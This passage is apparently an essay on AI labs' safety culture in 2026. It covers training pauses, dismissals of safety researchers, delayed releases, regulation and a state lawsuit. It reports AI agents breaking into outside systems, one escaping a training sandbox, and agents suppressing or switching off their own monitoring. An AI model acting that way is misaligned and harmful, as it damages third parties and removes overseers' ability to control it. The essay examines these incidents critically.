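### Stopping after the damage

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, which was meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August, TheWrap reports. Those engineers would otherwise have been working on products.

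Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that train and run its models.

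Both companies acted only after their models had broken into other people's systems. Anthropic's halt also had a drawback. Companies learn what their models can do by testing their hacking ability, so a long halt would have left Anthropic knowing less about the danger.

In September OpenAI paused work again, this time on training and testing its most capable models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the pause followed an agent's escape from a training sandbox, and that OpenAI later said it came "at a real competitive cost". The escape happened during training and had no known victim, so it was closer to a near miss than the attack on Hugging Face was. That makes this pause somewhat better evidence of caution. But OpenAI was also under more scrutiny by then. That month the research group Transluce revealed that OpenAI agents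 had hacked US and Australian government websites.

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance what the model could do against its unauthorised behaviour. Judged by its timing, this was OpenAI's best decision of the year, because the company gave up a planned release before any customer had the model. It also acted on its staff's advice, whereas Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers who advised against launching Challenger. But holding back a release doesn't remove the danger inside the company, because the summer's break-ins all began with models under test.

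### Three dismissals

Apparently in the same week, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't identify the information.

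The researchers gave a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had cited how he communicated with METR as its reason for firing him, and had done so only verbally. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking anything. In a letter to the company's oversight groups, the researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

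The podcaster Rob Wiblin suspects the stated reasons for the firings were a pretext, because they differed from person to person even though the three meetings were held at the same time. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that traces the firings to a leak investigation, which fits OpenAI's account better. OpenAI does have secrets worth protecting, including some that would help a careless competitor.

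Outsiders can't tell who is right. But OpenAI may have harmed its safety culture by explaining so little, even if it had good grounds for the dismissals. A just culture, as Reason describes it, depends on a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Suppose a researcher still at OpenAI notices that a model has been hiding its reasoning, and an evaluator asks her about it. She knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over something they told outsiders, but not what it was, so her safest choice is to say as little as possible.

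Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. But in mid-November the company announced that teams from METR and Apollo Research would independently evaluate the safety of its models, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to escape scrutiny.

### Six weeks in November

On 30 November Anthropic said it was putting off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

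This decision looks the most like prevention of any that year, because the model didn't exist yet and so had hurt nobody. But it followed a summer of incidents, including Anthropic's own. It also went beyond Anthropic's policy, which since February had not committed the company to pause unless it had a significant lead. Amodei said that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

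A company with a three-month lead would therefore give up about half of it by delaying six weeks. After Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff, METR had also estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks of lost work would set it back as far as twelve weeks would have in 2025. But Anthropic didn't lose all of that work. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that it continued research on a smaller scale, and some of what it learns may improve the eventual training run.

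Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for its caution. The company had been on the stock market for eleven days, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading can reflect many things. Shareholders may have thought that a delay reduced the risk of a disaster or a lawsuit. If so, caution was in the company's financial interest, which makes this weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution made its share price fall.

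The same day, the company announced that it was moving more than 100 further employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. It said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei said was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. It had also delayed full internal use of one advanced model to test it further, a useful precaution because a misbehaving model can reach the company's own systems first.

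Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference is easy to explain, because Anthropic wouldn't fall behind its competitors if they all had to wait. But its voluntary wait is still less than a quarter as long as the one it thinks the public needs.

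Altman and Brockman also published an essay that day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They favoured measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words.

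Constantin points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Without those details, OpenAI gives up little by proposing a limit. A small exception is publishing its perplexity scores, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) says the company considers commercially sensitive. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model is allowed to do. Two models with the same score would pose very different risks if one could only answer questions and the other could run code on the company's servers. OpenAI wants other tests alongside perplexity, and says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

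### What the law requires

Nobody could have taken Anthropic to court for starting in November as planned, because the binding rules on AI companies cover other things, mostly what they must assess and disclose.

The European Union comes closest to regulating safety culture itself. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models there to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The code asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". The signs it lists include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions about risk, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025,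 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

These signs resemble INSAG's list for nuclear plants, and a company can fake them in the same ways. A survey at OpenAI after the dismissals, for example, might get reassuring answers from people who were afraid to be candid. The code also tells companies not to retaliate against staff who report serious risks to the authorities, but this might not have protected Korbak, because METR isn't an authority.

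US states have gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that together cover safety plans, independent evaluation and incident reporting. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. California's requires companies to report "critical" incidents, but WVIA says that the threshold is high and that, outside the official investigations, companies had little legal obligation to disclose events like those of the summer.

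Legal compliance can also become separate from safety work. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own policy alongside it. A company has good reason to do this, since its lawyers will want the enforceable document to promise as little as possible. But it means that courts can't enforce the company's more ambitious promises.

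### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He had already subpoenaed the company (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By September more than 15 states had opened investigations.

The suit relies on old, general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. Bonta says that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and saying that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every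 major AI lab had found. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google show that this is partly true, but competitors' poor containment doesn't excuse a company's own.

*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. It could be much larger if a court counted violations differently, for example by the number of customers the company misled. More importantly, Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI monitor its models, test them securely, and give up any profits it made from risky practices. Such an order would bind OpenAI in a way that its own promises do not, and other AI companies would have to consider whether they might be sued next.

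The lawsuit may also make companies less candid. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. After seeing the state use that disclosure, a lawyer might advise the company to write a vaguer one next time. AI companies have no equivalent of the protection American pilots get when they report a mistake to NASA, although a state could hardly let a company escape responsibility for a serious attack just because it had admitted it.

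### Promises, staff and shareholders

In September, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and outside checks, but the government can't take a company to court for breaking it. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI endangering humanity as a "hoax", so his administration seems unlikely to turn the accord into law.

The most substantial voluntary measure is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with employee-like access so that they can see what it does between public releases. On 12 September, Anthropic promised to admit some in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and OpenAI followed within hours. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

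Zvi says that neither company has given evaluators quite the access it promised, because both have intellectual property to hide. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal agency that tests AI models, told the Associated Press in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that the companies were choosing their own evaluators and setting their own terms for audits when they could have asked for more oversight from his old agency. He now works for Transluce, which evaluates AI models and would presumably gain from more auditing, whether private or federal, but he is right that the companies hold the power. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company and perhaps the public, but she can't stop the training run, and the company can decline to invite her back.

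The companies also know little about each other. Asked on 18 November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, Altman said, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing". The chief executive of a nuclear utility could have answered a similar question about another utility, because he learned at INPO's meetings which plants were weak.

Staff have put more pressure on AI companies than most outsiders could. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew responses from lawmakers in both parties, and Amodei first called for a slowdown four days later. Companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so a public resignation can hurt recruitment as well as reputation.

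Amodei tries to use this competition deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This resembles Johnson's finding about OSHA's press releases, that employers seemed to fear their workers' reaction more than the fine. But Zvi points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of.

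Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its new shareholders will expect it to grow. OpenAI put off its own listing until 2027, citing safety. If safety was the main reason, the decision was expensive, since a listing is one of the quickest ways for a company to raise the money it needs for data centres. But by then OpenAI was also facing investigations in more than 15 states, which would have made its shares harder to sell.

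### Concern or strategy

The companies most able to profit from AI may be sincere when they ask the government to restrain it. Anthropic says it has called for regulation for several years, and Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, before the company existed. He is also asking for rules that would hurt Anthropic. Under his November framework, regulators could block the training or release of its models, and companies that obeyed the rules could still have to pay for harm they caused through carelessness.

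Critics have offered several cynical explanations for why AI companies talk about the dangers of AI. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the big companies were using safety to keep out smaller competitors and reassure investors before going public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from present dangers such as AI in warfare. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, is very worried about extinction himself, but he thought the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's desire to do something about it.

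Rolfes's theory fits some proposals better than others. Compulsory audits would help the leading companies because they cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, but a waiting period that applies only to models more capable than any before them would mostly restrict the leading companies.

The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately in the autumn is better evidence of what the company wanted than anyone's speeches, because Anthropic chose the wording. According to Wiblin, the Commerce Secretary would have had to personally approve any case for stopping a training run and take it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have had to prove that the danger was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and show that no milder measure would be enough. The judge would have given no special weight to the regulator's view.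 Any order would have expired after 45 days, which is only slightly longer than the delay Anthropic later chose for itself.

If a company's new model had twice switched off its own monitoring and nobody there could explain why, most safety engineers would want to stop training and find out. Under the draft, the government would probably have failed to stop it, because it couldn't have said how or when a catastrophe would happen. After Piper Alpha, Cullen wanted the burden of proof to fall on the operator, who would have to show that its platform was safe. Even the makers of AI don't fully understand it, so whoever has to prove the case will often lose, and the choice of who bears that burden largely decides whether training continues.

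The draft would also have barred states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, which would have undone most of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Another clause seemed meant to stop states from halting a dangerous model themselves, but the leaked text didn't link it to the provision that would have given it effect. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court.

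Even he had some sympathy for Anthropic. Parts of the Trump administration had been very hostile to the company, so it had reason to fear that officials would use a broad power against it and ignore real dangers elsewhere. That fear would explain a high bar for the federal government, but not taking power away from the states, which would have been the obvious check on a hostile president.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the draft, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, though he attributed the trouble to communication. The company said it would rewrite the clauses on state law. By the end of November its public position had moved much closer to its critics'. Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to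 assess the risks before they began training, and regulators to have the power to block it if the risks were unacceptable.

The critics therefore seem to have achieved something, and a company that only wanted to protect itself might have refused to change. But Anthropic changed its position after the draft leaked. It may have been sincere in both the first draft and the later essay, since people can believe that AI is dangerous and that they are the right ones to decide when to stop. According to Wiblin, Amodei puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, so he presumably wants somebody to be able to stop it. The draft suggests he was less sure that it should be somebody outside the company.

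### A place on Hudson's ladder

Hudson hasn't placed any AI company on his ladder, so any comparison is rough.

OpenAI's pauses in August and September fit the reactive stage. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was better, because the company acted on its researchers' warnings before the public had the model. But the stages above calculative require people to volunteer bad news, and the dismissals gave OpenAI's staff a reason to hesitate.

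Anthropic looks calculative, with some proactive decisions, such as searching its old test runs for break-ins and delaying a model that hadn't yet caused any trouble. But a proactive company would probably also have secured its tests before its models broke into three other organisations, and would not have needed a summer of accidents to raise its standards. Zvi says that OpenAI doesn't hire the kind of safety experts from other industries that Robinson wanted, and that, as far as he knows, Anthropic and Google don't either.

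Judging by its hacking incidents, Google looks reactive at best, because it went public only when a reporter asked. But one disclosure is little evidence for judging a company of that size, and Zvi has found some of its risk reports useful. Meta said its incident was caused by a misconfigured test. That may be accurate, but such an explanation can end an inquiry before anyone asks why a misconfiguration was enough to let the model out. xAI has too little public information to judge. Zvi worries that both Meta and xAI could write risk reports that meet a legal requirement without revealing much, and Meta's refusal to sign the European code gives outsiders one less way to find out what its reports leave out.

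None of these companies seems close to the generative stage, though their leaders talk about danger more than oil executives did. An AI company would have Hudson's "chronic unease" if an engineer could stop a training run on a hunch without having to justify it. Anthropic will face a similar choice in January, when it has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to start training. If the work isn't ready and a competitor is about to release a better model, it would be much harder to attribute another delay to the share price.
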